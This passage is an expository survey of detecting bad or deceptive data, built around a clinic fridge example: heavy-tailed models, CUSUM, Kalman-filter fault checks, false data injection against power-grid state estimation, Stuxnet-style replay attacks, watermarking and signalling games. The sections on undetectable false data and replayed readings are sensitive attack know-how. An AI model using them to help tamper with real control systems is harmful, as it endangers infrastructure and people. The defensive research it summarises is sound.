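When the thermometer's errors have the heavy tail, a moderately high reading raises the clinic's estimate, but a very high one hardly changes it. When the prior has the heavy tail instead, a very high reading leads the clinic to drop its expectation and trust the thermometer. In both cases, the clinic discounts the source with the heavier tail because that source is more likely to be far off.

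The idea goes back to de Finetti in 1961, and Dawid (1973) and O'Hagan (1979) were among those who developed a formal theory, according to *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021). O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) reviewed fifty years of this work in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. The proofs they collected show that a model wholly or partly rejects one source as the conflict becomes more extreme. They warned that the proofs covered much simpler models than statisticians routinely use. Later work has extended these proofs to linear regression, and *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) gives a shorter argument that others could adapt to further models.

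Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, say that light-tailed priors may be called "dogmatic". They point out that people often know roughly where a quantity lies but very little about the tails of its distribution, and the tails are what matter when the prior and the data conflict.

The clinic's table shows how serious the wrong choice of distribution can be. With a normal prior and a heavy-tailed distribution for thermometer error, the clinic would need about 35 independent readings of 25 °C before it accepted that the temperature was near 25 °C. Refrigerators fail more often than that prior allows, so the prior needs a heavy tail too. If both distributions are Cauchy, one reading of 25 °C gives a posterior with two equal peaks, near 5 and near 25 °C. The average is still 15 °C, but the clinic can see that 15 °C is improbable. A second independent reading of 25 °C then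 makes a temperature near 25 °C roughly 200 times as probable as one near 5 °C.

### A mixture of good and bad readings

Another approach is to suppose that most readings are good and a few are bad. In 1968 the statisticians George Box and George Tiao analysed a model of this kind, which John Tukey had introduced in 1960. If x is the true value and y is the reading, the density of y is:

p(y given x) = (1 − α) × N(y; x, σ) + α × N(y; x, kσ)

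Here N(y; x, σ) is a normal density centred on x with standard deviation σ. A share α of readings are bad, and their errors spread k times as widely as those of good readings. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular reading is bad is the second term divided by the total.

A flat distribution may be more realistic than a wide normal one for a broken sensor that could show anything. Suppose 1% of readings are bad and spread evenly over a range of 100 units, while good readings are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. The probability density from bad readings is 0.01 × 1/100, or 0.0001, everywhere in the range. The density from good readings is 0.99 × 0.399 × exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the true value. The two are equal when z is about 4.1, so a reading beyond that distance is more likely to be bad than good.

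The probability that a reading is bad rises quickly, from about 2% at three standard deviations to 43% at four and 98.5% at five. The dividing line barely depends on the guesses, because the normal density falls so fast. It moves to 3.4 standard deviations if 10% of readings are bad, and to 4.6 if 0.1% are. Under Box and Tiao's version, with 1% bad readings and k = 10, it is 3.7.

Instead of deleting every reading beyond a cutoff, an agent can calculate one estimate assuming a reading is good and another assuming it is bad, then average the two, weighting each by the probability that its assumption is correct. A reading just short of the cutoff then has reduced influence, and a reading far beyond it has almost none.

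### The same idea in human perception

People seem to do something similar when they combine sight and sound. A ventriloquist's audience hears the voice as coming from the puppet because the puppet's mouth moves in time with the words. But if a sound comes from far enough from the puppet, the audience treats it as a separate event.

In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) tested this with 20 students at the California Institute of Technology. On each trial, the students were shown a visual pattern for 35 milliseconds, played a burst of noise through headphones, or given both at once. Each pattern or noise came from one of five positions, 5 degrees apart. The students pressed one button to report where they saw the pattern and another to report where they heard the noise, and got no feedback. The researchers discarded the data from one student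 who could hardly locate sounds.

In the researchers' model, the two signals have a common source with some prior probability and separate sources otherwise. An ideal observer calculates the probability of a common source from how far apart the signals seem to be, and then estimates the position of the sound:

estimate = P(common) × combined estimate + P(separate) × estimate from sound alone

On average, the fitted errors were about 2.1 degrees for sight and 9.2 degrees for hearing, and the fitted prior probability of a common source was 0.28. People also expected signals to come from near the centre. With these values, a sound that seems to come from straight ahead and a flash that seems to be 5 degrees to the right have a 36% chance of sharing a source. If they do share one, its estimated position is 4.6 degrees to the right. The observer therefore places the sound 36% of the way from straight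 ahead to that point, at about 1.6 degrees. If the sound seems to be 10 degrees to the left and the flash 10 degrees to the right, the chance of a common source drops to 8%.

The four-parameter model accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies pooled across the students. When the researchers fitted it to half the data and tested it on the other half, it still accounted for 96%. They also compared it with rival models on each student's responses. A log-likelihood of −25 relative to their model means that the responses were e^25, or about 70 billion, times less probable under the rival.

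| Model | Average log-likelihood relative to the causal model |
|---|---|
| Always combine sight and sound | −311 |
| Never combine them | −25 |
| Bresciani and colleagues: a preference for nearby positions | −22 |
| Roach and colleagues: the same, plus a constant for unrelated positions | −18 |
| Same causal model, but choose the most probable position instead of averaging | −11 |

A second data set, from another laboratory, included people's judgments about whether the sight and sound had one cause. The model explained 72% of the variance in these judgments. It also explained the strange result that when people judged that there were two causes, they placed the sound slightly further from the flash than it really was. Hearing is noisy, so the sound sometimes seems close to the flash by chance, and on those trials people report one cause. The trials on which they report two causes are therefore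 the ones on which noise made the sound seem further away.

*Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a later review, describes the same gradual change from combining signals to separating them as the distance between them grows, and reports evidence of causal inference in humans and other primates. These results show that people's answers resemble an ideal observer's in a simple task, but Körding and colleagues say there is no reason for the nervous system to be optimal in all circumstances.

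### Prediction errors in a stream of readings

The mixture model accounts for good and bad readings but not for a real change in temperature. The clinic could add a third term for that, but a single reading far from the expected value can be about as probable after a real change as from a bad sensor, so that reading alone wouldn't show which had happened. Later readings are more useful because they usually return to the earlier level after a stray value but not after a real change.

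The standard tool for following a changing quantity is the *Kalman filter*, an algorithm from control engineering. It keeps an estimate and the variance of that estimate, and handles each new reading in three steps:

1. Predict the next reading, and increase the variance to allow for changes since the last one. Call the new variance P.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual reading. The result is the *innovation*, or prediction error. Its expected variance is S = P + R, where R is the variance of the sensor's noise.
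3. Move the estimate towards the reading by a fraction K = P/S of the innovation.

Suppose the filter predicts 5 °C with P = 0.25, the sensor has R = 1, and the reading is 8 °C. The innovation is 3, S is 1.25 and K is 0.2, so the new estimate is 5.6 °C.

To check whether the innovation is too large, the agent squares it and divides by S. The result is called the normalised innovation squared, and *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses it to find faults in teams of robots. If the model is right and the noise is normal, this value follows a *chi-squared distribution* with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of the square of a standard normal variable. It then exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. The clinic's value is 9/1.25 = 7.2, so a test at the 1% level raises an alarm.

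A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every second, gives 864 false alarms a day, far more than the number of real failures. The robot study's detector marks a robot as suspect only after an alarm has persisted for several readings, and as faulty only after it has persisted longer. If innovations are independent, requiring three alarms in a row cuts the false alarms to about one every 12 days, but then only a large change will be detected quickly.

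Adding up the squared innovations over a window of readings is more sensitive to gradual faults, as *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) explains. When nothing is wrong, the total over T readings averages T. All these thresholds depend on the noise model, though. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables Using Distributed Deformation Sensing* (2026) recommends setting the threshold from real data if disturbances aren't normally distributed or tend to persist from one reading to the next. Persistent disturbances are particularly bad for the three-in-a-row rule because one false alarm makes another more likely.

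### The CUSUM rule

A refrigerator that is slowly losing its ability to cool might produce a long run of readings that are each slightly too high, with no single reading high enough to raise an alarm. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which adds up such small deviations.

The agent first divides each innovation by its standard deviation to get z. It then subtracts an allowance k and adds the result to a running total G, which it resets to zero whenever it would become negative:

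new G = max(0, old G + z − k)

It raises an alarm when G passes a threshold h. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, catches falls. Here is the upward total with k = 0.5 and h = 4:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The alarm sounds at the eighth reading, although no single value of z is large enough to fail the 1% test.

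The allowance is half the shift the agent most wants to detect. If the errors are normal, each reading then adds an amount proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "shifted" and "not shifted". CUSUM therefore accumulates evidence as Bayes' rule does, except that resetting to zero allows for a change that begins at any time.

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. These approximate figures are for independent normal errors, one reading a second, k = 0.5, and a real shift of one standard deviation:

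| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 8 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 2.7 hours | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 20 hours | 20 seconds |

The delay grows steadily with the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Testing each reading separately is much slower to detect a shift this small. At one false alarm a day, it needs a threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations and would take 47 minutes on average, compared with about 21 seconds for CUSUM.

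*Beyond boundaries* (2024) notes in its account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work that no procedure has the shortest average delay for every possible time of change. In 1971 Lorden instead fixed the average time to a false alarm and compared procedures by their longest expected delay across all possible change times and earlier readings. He showed that CUSUM is close to optimal on this measure when false alarms are very rare. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes George Moustakides's 1986 proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal on this measure, and explains that the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is better on a measure suited to changes that come after a very long wait. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) calls Lorden's measure pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible earlier readings.

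These results assume that the prediction doesn't adapt to the change, but a Kalman filter's prediction does, which can hide a lasting shift. If the filter is tuned so that its gain K is 0.044, half of a sudden jump disappears from the innovations after about 16 readings. CUSUM must either reach its threshold before then or have a fixed reference to compare with. An attacker who knows the threshold can also keep every error small enough to avoid an alarm.

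### Running one model for each explanation

An alarm shows that the readings no longer fit the model of normal operation. To find out why, the agent can run a separate filter for each possible explanation and compare how well the filters predict later readings. After each reading, it updates the probability of each explanation by Bayes' rule, using the probability density that the explanation's filter assigned to that reading.

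Suppose a clinic's fridge thermometer has averaged 5 °C for weeks, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and then gives a higher reading. Someone may have left the door ajar, in which case the readings would rise by 1 °C every ten minutes. Or a knock may have shifted the probe's calibration, in which case they would rise by 1 °C once and then level off.

| Reading | Door ajar predicts | Knocked probe predicts | Likelihood ratio for the door |
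|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 6.9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 8.2 | 8 | 6 | 15,000 |

The first reading doesn't help. After three readings, the likelihood ratio is about 73,000, which would outweigh even a strong prior belief that the probe was at fault.

If the real fault isn't on the agent's list, the least bad model can still end up with nearly all the probability. To guard against this, *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) applies a chi-squared test to each model. A model whose recent innovations are too large or too small gets a likelihood of zero for that step. If every model fails, the agent resets them all to equal probability and keeps observing, since even the true model will occasionally fail by chance. If no model reaches 95% probability by the end, the agent reports that the fault isn't on its list.

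Kong and colleagues tested this on a simulated pair of water tanks that could leak in three ways, with 500 trials for each setting. In 20% of trials, the true fault was not on the agent's list. Without the test and the reset, the failure rate settled at 20%, because the agent kept choosing a listed fault. With the test alone, it settled at up to 4%, because the agent sometimes wrongly rejected the true model. With both, it fell towards zero as the agent used longer runs of readings.

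In tests on a simulated Mars satellite, an agent that only watched normal manoeuvres failed to identify weak thrust about one of the satellite's axes in more than 45% of trials. Longer runs weren't enough to fix this, because the manoeuvres didn't make the competing models' predictions differ enough. Kong and colleagues then let the agent choose control commands for which the models predicted clearly different results, and the failures fell rapidly. They compare this to tapping a car's brakes to expose a hidden fault. The clinic's staff could similarly lower the thermostat by a degree to see whether the probe responds. This would reveal a jammed probe but not a knocked one, which would still respond normally.

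### When the readings cannot separate a fault from a change

If the probe in the last example had drifted upwards by 1 °C every ten minutes, it would have matched the open door exactly. The likelihood ratio would have stayed at 1 forever. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves the general result. Write each reading as:

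reading = true value + sensor bias + noise

A 3 °C rise in the true temperature and a 3 °C rise in the sensor's bias produce exactly the same distribution of readings. No test that uses only that sensor's readings can tell them apart better than chance, however long it runs. The same applies to a slow drift in the sensor and a slow trend in the true temperature.

To tell a bad reading from a real change, the agent needs information beyond the readings themselves, and a physical limit may be enough. If a full refrigerator can't warm by more than 0.5 °C a minute, a reported jump of 20 °C in ten minutes must come from a fault or a false message. A jump of 3 °C in the same time is within that limit, so it could be a real change or a bad reading.

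An agent can tell even a slow thermometer drift from real warming if a second sensor measures how fast the true temperature is changing. The agent adds up the measured changes and compares the total with the change in the thermometer's reading. If the store is really warming, the two agree. If the thermometer is drifting by 0.01 °C per reading and each measurement of change has a random error of 0.05 °C, the gap after 100 readings is 1 °C and the typical accumulated error is 0.5 °C. After 400 readings, the gap is 4 °C and the typical error is 1 °C, because a steady drift grows in proportion to time and accumulated random error grows only with its square root. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) uses a similar method for a group of related sensors, in this case rain gauges. It treats the true rainfall and the condition of each gauge as separate unknowns, and uses all the readings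 together to calculate the probability that each gauge is faulty.

Klymenko also built a detector that combines a Kalman filter, CUSUM and checks for problems like stuck values and repeated segments. It attributes each alarm to a real change, an instrument fault or data corruption on the way to the software, or leaves the cause undetermined. He tested it on readings from a single channel.

| Test data | Events detected | Correct cause, if detected | False alarms per hour |
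|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tank and heated vessel (2,942 events) | 96.3% | 91.2% | 0.22 |
| Recorded industrial signals with added events (2,040) | 80.8% | 84.5% | 3.6 |
| Water-circulation rig with real disturbances (33 experiments) | 32 of 33 | – | 46 |

In the simulations, the detector flagged 207 slow sensor drifts but correctly attributed only 2 to the instrument, and it classified 176 of the others as real changes. When Klymenko added a sensor for the rate of change, the detector correctly identified 198 of 213. The failures were therefore mostly the ones his proof predicted, and a better algorithm for a single channel wouldn't have fixed them.

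The false alarm rate depends much more on the setting. Klymenko designed both the simulations and the detector, and the simulations obeyed the speed limits that the detector relies on. On the water rig, the detector gave over 1,000 false alarms a day, about four times as many as a simple test that compared each reading with the recent average.

Using more sensors creates another problem when a system predicts each sensor's reading from the others, because one bad sensor spoils the predictions for the good ones. The sensor that looks most wrong may then be healthy. Dahiya and Gupta (2026) studied this problem on diesel engine measurements in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*. Their system replaced each suspect reading with an estimate and checked whether the other predictions improved. In 31,500 groups of readings with artificial faults, it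 gave a diagnosis for 77.3%, and 92.1% of those diagnoses identified both the sensor and the fault correctly. Choosing the sensor with the largest error did almost as well, at 91.8%.

It also diagnosed faults in 6.7% of healthy groups, all in one of the seven sets of engine speeds that the researchers held back for testing. At these rates, if only 1% of groups contained a fault, about nine in ten fault diagnoses would be of healthy groups. For kinds of fault that weren't in its training data, including stuck readings and two faulty sensors at once, it diagnosed a fault it had been trained on at least 90% of the time.

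An uncorrected fault can also become harder to separate from a real change. *OperAItor* (2026) tests a system for running chemical plants by adding a constant error to a reactor's pressure sensor. At first, the main sign was that the pressure reading no longer had its usual relationship to the other measurements, and the monitor confirmed a problem within a minute. About half an hour later, the plant's controls had reacted to the false reading for long enough to disturb the process itself.

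## Facing a deceiver who anticipates the detector

A fault produces errors regardless of where the clinic has set its alarm, but a thief who knows the setting can choose errors just small enough not to trigger it. The clinic can therefore learn little about how well a detector would catch a thief from how well it has caught faults.

A detector can limit the damage even if the thief knows how it works. Suppose the thief controls every reading and the clinic uses the CUSUM rule with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4. The running total is at least the sum of the errors minus 0.5 per reading, so the thief can add at most 4 + 0.5n standard deviations of upward error over n readings without an alarm. That is 54 over 100 readings, compared with about 258 if the clinic tested each reading separately at the 1% level. Tightening the rule enough to reduce this error to zero would make ordinary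 noise set off constant false alarms. To do better, the clinic needs something that the thief can't alter or can't predict.

### False data that fits the model

Suppose a clinic has two cold rooms, both at 5 °C. Each has a thermometer, and a third instrument measures how much warmer room 1 is than room 2. The correct readings are 5, 5 and 0.

If a thief adds 6 to the first thermometer, the readings become 11, 5 and 0, which no pair of temperatures can produce. The best fit is 9 °C and 7 °C, which misses every reading by 2 degrees, so the clinic can see that something is wrong. But if the thief also adds 6 to the third instrument, the readings are 11, 5 and 6. These fit perfectly with room 1 at 11 °C, so no test of whether the readings agree will raise an alarm.

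Electricity grids have the same weakness on a larger scale. Operators estimate the state of a grid from many meters, often with a linear model:

z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of unknown quantities, z is the list of readings, e is the list of meter errors, and H is a table of numbers that gives each quantity's effect on each reading. The computer finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, and raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

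Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that some false data leaves this test unaffected. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is unchanged, so no choice of threshold helps, and the attacker can make the error c as large as they like. In the cold rooms, c is (6, 0) and Hc is (6, 0, 6).

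Existing methods for finding several related bad readings at once relied on the same residual test to detect that anything was wrong. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that an attacker usually needed to control only ten meters to put a particular error into one quantity.

A real attacker would face more obstacles. A longer 2011 version of the same researchers' article points out that the attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are in guarded places, and experienced operators might notice something odd. The linear model is also only an approximation, and is less accurate for large grids. But the false data doesn't have to fit the model perfectly, because any real test tolerates small meter errors. The 2011 article shows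 how an attacker could use that tolerance to do more harm.

### Protecting some of the measurements

The clinic can defend itself by protecting both cold-room thermometers. If the thief can't alter either one, the first two entries of Hc must be zero, which forces c to be zero. Any tampering with the third instrument will then show up in the residual. If the clinic protects only the thermometer in room 1, the thief can still change the estimate for room 2 by altering the other two instruments together.

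*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, a response to the 2009 paper, shows that in the linear model, protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set contains just enough readings to calculate every unknown quantity, so it needs one protected meter for each unknown. The operator can also check some of the quantities independently.

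A clinic with two cold rooms could lock up two thermometers, but a large grid has hundreds of unknowns, so protecting enough meters can be expensive. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for the cheapest set of meters to protect when an operator needs to secure only certain quantities.

Detecting false data takes fewer good sensors than correcting it. Correcting for q bad sensors requires every pair of possible states to differ on at least 2q + 1 sensors, but detecting that something is wrong requires only q + 1. A change in one cold room's temperature affects two instruments, so the clinic can detect that one instrument has been altered but can't always tell which.

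### Replayed readings and a secret signal

An attacker who can copy old sensor readings doesn't need a model of the system. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes how the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant spin fast enough to tear themselves apart. Before each attack, the worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop so that neither the alarm software nor the operators would notice. The notice for CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares this kind of attack to intruders replaying security camera footage.

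Replayed readings are hard to detect because they were once genuine and have the same average, spread and patterns as current readings. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, explains that whether an ordinary detector catches the attack depends on the control system. In some systems, the controller's predictions diverge from the replayed readings and the detector almost certainly catches the attack, but in others the two converge and the detector soon raises alarms no more often than in normal operation.

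Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal, which engineers now call a *physical watermark*, to the control input. The latest random changes affect genuine readings but not a recording, which reflects only earlier changes.

Suppose the clinic's controller secretly nudges the refrigerator up or down by 0.2 °C at random before each reading, and the readings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. A single nudge is too small to see, but the clinic can take each reading's departure from 5 °C, reverse its sign if the nudge was down, and average the results. The average will be near 0.2 °C for genuine readings and near 0 °C for replayed ones. After 100 readings, the random error in this average is about 0.05 °C. If the clinic raises an alarm whenever the average is below 0.1 °C, it has about a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 3% chance of missing a replay.

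Halving the nudges to 0.1 °C would require 400 readings for the same accuracy. If harm grows with the square of the temperature change, the usual assumption in control theory, each nudge would do a quarter of the harm. Smaller nudges would therefore give the clinic better temperature control but slower detection.

Liu, Mo and Johansson give exact formulas for this choice. For a system with one input and one measured quantity, they reduce to:

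extra control cost = (V + B²S) × Q

rise in the detector's average value = 2C²U / P

Q is the variance of the random signal, and V is the penalty on control effort. B is how strongly the input affects the system, and S measures the long-run performance loss from disturbing it. U is the lasting variation that the random signal causes in the controller's estimates during a replay. C converts the state into a reading, and P is the normal variance of the prediction errors. U grows in proportion to Q, so the performance loss and the benefit do too.

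In a system whose next value is its last value plus the control input plus noise, with every penalty and noise variance equal to 1, the control cost without a watermark is 2.24. A watermark with a variance of 0.2 raises this cost by 0.52, or 23%. During a replay, the watermark raises the average normalised innovation squared from 1 to 1.16. This increase is small, so the detector needs hundreds of readings to identify a replay with confidence. Checking for the particular random changes the controller made, as in the refrigerator example, uses more of the available information.

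A designer can limit how much the added signal may worsen control performance, then find the signal that best exposes a replay within that limit, as *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes. In the standard theory, the signal's size doesn't change the best control rule, so the designer can choose the rule and the signal separately. But very weak signals may not be worthwhile. In a simulation of four connected water tanks, *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) found that the detection delay rose sharply once the signal fell below a certain strength.

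Other designs try to disturb the system less. *Delay-Induced Watermarking* (2024) adds a randomly delayed version of the system's estimated state to the control input, and applies this method to a temperature controller. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe a scheme that marks each sensor's output and removes the mark before the controller uses it, so the mark doesn't disturb the system at all when nobody is attacking.

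A watermark, a random signal added by the device that carries out the control commands, works only while the attacker doesn't know it. According to Satchidanandan and Kumar in *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, a malicious sensor that doesn't know the signal can't add significant distortion without being detected. An attacker who could see the signal and knew how the system responds to it could add the expected traces to the false readings. Watermarks also can't expose someone who holds a warm bottle against a temperature probe, because the probe would still be working properly.

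### A source with a reason to lie

The clinic can't add a watermark to a phone call, so if a caller warns that the power is about to fail, the staff have to consider why the caller might say so. Game theorists model this as a *signalling game*, in which a sender knows something the receiver doesn't, such as whether the sender is honest, and chooses a message. The receiver sees only the message and decides what to do.

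Suppose a source is a deceiver with probability 0.2. Honest sources raise an alarm 10% of the time, always for a good reason. Deceivers never have a real problem to report but want the clinic to respond. If deceivers always raise an alarm, the probability that an alarm comes from an honest source is:

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.29

If the clinic responds only when this probability is at least 0.5, it will ignore every alarm, and the deceivers will achieve nothing. They can do better by raising false alarms less often. If they raise them at rate p, an alarm is honest with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.2p), which is at least 0.5 when p is 0.4 or less. Deceivers who want as many responses as possible therefore raise false alarms 40% of the time.

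At that rate, 1,000 contacts produce 80 genuine alarms and 80 false ones. A threshold of 0.5 means that responding to a false alarm loses as much as responding to a genuine one gains, so the deceivers have left the clinic no better off responding to all 160 alarms than ignoring them all.

The highest false alarm rate that still gets a response depends on the clinic's threshold:

| Clinic responds if the alarm is honest with probability at least | Highest false alarm rate that still works |
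|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 4.4% |

A clinic that would lose a lot by ignoring a real alarm should have a low threshold, as the first section explained, but a low threshold also makes the clinic easier to exploit. The proportion of deceivers matters too. With a threshold of 0.5, the clinic should still respond to alarms if fewer than 1 source in 11 is a deceiver, even if every deceiver raises an alarm every time.

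Deceivers have a reason to hold back only if the clinic can learn their usual rate of false alarms, or if false alarms have a downside for them. Suppose a successful false alarm is worth 10 to the deceiver, and the risk of getting caught subtracts 2 from the value of every attempt. The clinic can then respond to a random 20% of alarms, while deceivers raise false alarms 40% of the time. This is an *equilibrium*: neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. If the clinic responded more often, deceivers would raise an alarm every time. If it responded less often, they would stop, and the clinic would then do better by responding to every alarm.

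### Exaggeration, lying and deception

Many sources are neither fully honest nor determined to deceive. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's and who communicates through *cheap talk*, messages that are free to send and that nobody can check.

Suppose an engineer knows how urgent a clinic's repair is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The clinic wants its spending, on the same scale, to match the urgency, while the engineer wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual spending and the spending it wants. If the clinic believed the engineer's number, the engineer would add 0.1. The clinic would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the engineer would add more, and the clinic would soon learn nothing from exact numbers.

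A vaguer message can still be believable. In the most informative equilibrium, the engineer says "minor" if the urgency is below 0.3 and "serious" if it is above. The clinic responds with 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. When the urgency is exactly 0.3, the engineer wants 0.4, which is halfway between these responses, so either message is equally good. The engineer prefers "serious" above 0.3 and "minor" below it. If the engineer wanted at least 0.25 more than the clinic did, no message would carry any information.

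The clinic's beliefs are right on average here, so it isn't fooled, but it does lose detail. An agent can therefore learn something from a biased source by treating the source's precise claims as broad categories, provided it knows roughly how large the bias is.

Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) distinguishes lying from deception. A speaker lies by saying something they believe is false, given the accepted meaning of the words. Roughly, a message deceives if it leaves the listener with less accurate beliefs than another message the speaker could have sent.

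By these definitions, a lie doesn't have to deceive. If every engineer calls minor repairs "urgent" and every clinic knows it, the word is false but misleads nobody. Someone can also deceive without lying. A technician who knows that the probe has jammed might truthfully say "the thermometer shows 25 °C" to make the staff think that the vaccines are warm. To protect itself, the clinic has to consider not only whether each statement is true but also what the technician left out.

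### Deception that leaves evidence

In an ordinary signalling game, the receiver sees only the message, but real deceivers often give themselves away, perhaps through an unfamiliar phone number or a story that changes. Jeffrey Pawlick, Edward Colbert and Quanyan Zhu extended the game with a detector that sometimes warns the receiver when the sender is deceptive. In one surprising case they found, an accurate detector helps the deceiver.

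The alarm example shows how this can happen. Suppose the clinic gets a detector that flags 70% of false alarms and 10% of honest ones. If deceivers raise an alarm every time, an unflagged alarm is honest with probability 0.072/(0.072 + 0.06), or about 55%, so the clinic should respond to it. A flagged alarm is honest only about 5% of the time, so the clinic should ignore it.

The detector made alarms believable again, which helps everyone who sends one, including deceivers. They now get a response to 30% of their alarms, which is worth 3 per attempt on average. Subtracting the 2 they still lose on each attempt leaves a gain of 1, so they raise an alarm every time. Without the detector, they gained nothing on average. The clinic also benefits, because it now responds to 90% of honest alarms instead of 20%, and its responses do slightly more good than harm.

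A better detector removes the deceivers' advantage. If it flags 90% of false alarms and only unflagged alarms get a response, a deceiver gains 1 on average from each false alarm but loses 2 by raising it. In the new equilibrium, deceivers raise false alarms only about 4% of the time. This fits another finding by Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, that detectors that catch more deception encourage more honesty than detectors that rarely accuse honest senders.

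### Planning without knowing the deceiver's aims

These equilibria depend on *common knowledge*. The clinic must know what the deceiver would gain and lose, the deceiver must know that the clinic knows this, and so on. This condition is hard to meet because a thief is unlikely to tell the clinic what he would gain and lose.

A standard way to relax this assumption is to give each player a hidden *type*, such as "thief" or "prankster", and let the others update their beliefs about it. *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) uses this approach for a chase in which an evading robot hides which of several targets it wants to reach. The pursuer applies Bayes' rule to the evader's movements, but has to act before it is sure. In the paper's simulations, this learning greatly reduced the effect of initially misleading the pursuer. Deceiving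 the evader in return didn't always help the pursuer, since one with poor manoeuvrability could benefit from pretending to be agile, but an agile one gained nothing from pretending to be clumsy.

Everyone in this model still knows the full list of possible types. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, object that in many cases of deception there is no such public list. They use a *hypergame*, in which each player may have a different idea of what game they are playing. In their example, two players compete for a ball on a small grid, and one of them has a move that the other doesn't know exists. The deceiver plays normally for a while and then switches to a strategy that can use the hidden move. The opponent may notice that the play no longer matches what she expected, but only after a delay, which the deceiver takes into account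 when planning the switch.

Someone in the opponent's position again faces the problem of the incomplete list. For example, a clinic that has considered only thieves who alter the display assigns no probability to a thief who can also alter the records.

In *adversarial risk analysis*, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks introduced in 2009, the agent tries to predict the attacker's choice without requiring the two sides to share a model. The agent sets probability distributions over what the attacker might want and believe, draws many simulated attackers from them, and works out what each would do. It uses the share of attackers who choose an action as that action's probability, then maximises its own expected utility.

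Suppose the clinic doesn't know what a false alarm costs a deceiver, as a share of the gain from a successful one, or how often the deceiver expects the clinic to respond. For both, it treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In a simulation, deceivers raise an alarm if the response rate they expect is higher than the cost as a share of the gain, and about half of them do. An alarm is then honest with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.1), or 44%, so a clinic with a threshold of 0.5 should ignore it.

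Suppose the clinic instead thinks that deceivers never expect a response rate above 50%. Then only a quarter of the imaginary deceivers raise an alarm, the probability that an alarm is honest rises to 62%, and the clinic should respond. Changing the guess about what deceivers believe has reversed the decision. The deceiver's expectations might also depend on a guess about how the clinic thinks, and that guess on another, so the analyst has to stop somewhere and use a broad distribution.

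Roi Naveiro and colleagues, including Ríos Insua, applied the method to spam in 2019. Spammers add innocent words to their messages to get past filters. For each message, the new filter accounts for which original messages a spammer might have changed to produce it, and how likely simulated spammers would be to make each change. In tests, the ordinary filter became much less accurate when spammers altered their messages, while the filter with a model of the spammer lost far less accuracy. But the tests used simulated spammers, so the results don't show how well the filter would work against someone with quite different aims.

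The main objection to adversarial risk analysis is that its model of the attacker may be wrong. Equilibrium analysis has the same problem, though less visibly, because it assumes that the attacker is rational and has known aims. Adversarial risk analysis at least lets the clinic try several sets of assumptions and see whether its decision changes. The clinic can also keep checking the model against what the opponent does. *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that plans around its opponent's likely reactions and watches for signs that its model of the opponent is mistaken, because its plan might then stop working.

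### Attackers who plan to stay undetected

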